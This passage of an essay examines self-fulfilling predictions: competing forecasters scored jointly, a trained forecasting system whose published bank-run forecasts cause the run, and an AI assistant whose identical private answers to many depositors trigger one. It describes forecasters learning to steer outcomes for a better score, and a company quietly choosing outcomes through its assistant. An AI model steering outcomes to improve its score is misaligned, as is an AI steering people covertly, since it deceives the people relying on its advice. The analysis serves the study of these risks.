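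Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes making several forecasters compete, so that one can gain only what the others lose. With two forecasters, each would be rewarded for the amount by which he beats the other. If both forecast plan B honestly, they get the same score when the minister chooses it, so a forecaster who lied about plan A to make her choose B gains nothing. If both lie about plan A, either can gain by telling the truth. Provided the minister goes by the more hopeful forecast for each plan, she will then choose plan A, and the honest forecaster will score 0.21 against the liar's 0.69. Hudson proves that such competition lets the decision-maker identify and take the action she prefers. In small simulations, it also removed manipulative behaviour that a system had already learned.

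The competition works less well if one forecaster knows much more than the other. For example, a rival who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The better forecaster then beats him by the most by getting the best possible score, just as if there were no rival, and so again has reason to steer the outcome.

Depositors face a different problem, because no minister chooses for them. Suppose two competing forecasters announce the same chance of a run on the newspaper's bank. Neither beats the other, whether they announce 10% or 90%. Competition has therefore removed the reward for causing a run, but it hasn't added a reward for preventing one.

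### Who made the choice

Suppose a developer trains a general forecasting system on the Brier score and sells it to a newspaper, which publishes the system's forecasts about banks. Depositors read that a run is certain and withdraw their savings, and the bank fails even though nobody decided that it should. The developer never thought about banks, the newspaper never asked how the developer had trained the system, and each depositor acted sensibly given what the others were likely to do.

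The system even passes the orthogonality test, because no one's views about which outcome is desirable went into the forecast. The test is meant to catch deliberate steering, but here the steering comes from the training target. The developer can't call that target neutral, because it is known to push forecasts towards certainty.

Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, say that developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers have new responsibilities when a system's predictions shape outcomes. They add that researchers who study algorithmic fairness have concentrated on bias and discrimination and paid little attention to this problem. They do not list depositors among those responsible, which seems right, since a depositor cannot inspect the system or stop a run alone.

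The others should share responsibility according to what each can find out and change. The developer knows the training target and can use simulations to check whether the system exaggerates when its forecasts have influence, but she can't predict how every audience will respond. The newspaper knows its readers better and decides whether to publish. King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, count publishing a prediction as one way of using it, so the newspaper can't claim to be only a messenger. A regulator could require the developer and the newspaper to share what they know, since neither can see the danger alone.

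Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, suggest what such a requirement might cover. They are concerned with tools such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend and may itself affect whether they do. They propose "explainability-in-context", a standard that requires an account of how a tool interacts with the people and institutions around it. For the bank, this would mean finding out roughly what depositors would do after reading each possible forecast. The developer and the newspaper would then learn that more than one forecast could come true, and would have to choose between them openly or decide not to publish. They wouldn't learn this from an explanation of which data had most influenced the forecast.

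Ordinary monitoring may not reveal the problem to them either. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a survey published in January 2026, lists worsening performance among the possible consequences of predictions that influence their own data. But a self-fulfilling mistake, like the one behind the first police captain's crime predictions, doesn't make performance look worse. The same can happen in medicine (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*). If a model predicts that patients with a certain tumour will die soon even with treatment, and doctors therefore stop offering it, the patients will die soon and the model's record will remain excellent.

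It is harder to say how often accuracy training has led a real system to pick the worse of two self-fulfilling forecasts. King and Mertens mention reports of self-fulfilling predictions in credit scoring, hiring and policing. For example, a low credit score can make borrowing more expensive and so make default more likely. This shows that the score influenced the borrower, but to show that the system had a choice, an investigator would also have to establish that a higher score would have proved just as accurate. The evidence that accuracy training encourages steering is mainly proofs and small simulations, which show what a capable system would gain by steering but not how many systems in use have learned to do it.

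### Many people asking one model

A forecast can influence a crowd without being published. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that economists in the 1950s studied a single central forecast, whereas a modern predictive model makes separate predictions about many individuals. Each prediction may change one person's behaviour, and together they can change the outcome for everyone.

Suppose 40 of the 75 patient depositors at the 100-depositor bank privately ask the same AI assistant how likely a run is. It tells each of them 36%, which is just above their threshold of about 35%, so all 40 withdraw. The 25 who need cash also withdraw, which makes 65 withdrawals, and the run happens. If the assistant had said 34%, all 40 would have waited and the bank would have survived. The assistant's answer has the effect of a public announcement, although each depositor thinks of it as private advice.

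An engineer who measured the effect of one answer would find almost none, because a single depositor changes the number of withdrawals by only one. The danger comes from giving everyone the same answer. If the 40 had asked 40 different advisers, whose estimates were spread evenly around 35%, about 20 would have withdrawn. The total would have been 45, and those who waited would have received 1.54 each. A mistake in a shared model affects everyone who asks, so it doesn't partly cancel out as independent mistakes do. If the developers later retrain the assistant on what happened, it will learn to predict runs on similar banks with more confidence.

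Private answers are in some ways less powerful than a headline, because a depositor doesn't know who else has received the same answer. In the experiments with competing signals, private signals had less influence when they matched less often. But if most people use the same assistant and know that they do, someone who gets an alarming answer can guess that others have too. Private answers are also harder to correct, because a rival forecaster can dispute a newspaper's prediction but can't reply to thousands of private conversations.

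The company that runs the assistant may be the only one able to see that thousands of people are asking about the same bank. It is therefore best placed to recognise that its answers together have the effect of an announcement, and it should review them as carefully as a newspaper would review a front-page forecast. It could tell depositors what their deposit insurance covers, or what would happen if the government guaranteed the bank, without estimating the chance of a run. It could also have the assistant reassure everyone, which might save the bank. But it would then be choosing an outcome for people who believed they were getting individual advice, and hardly anyone outside the company would be able to tell.
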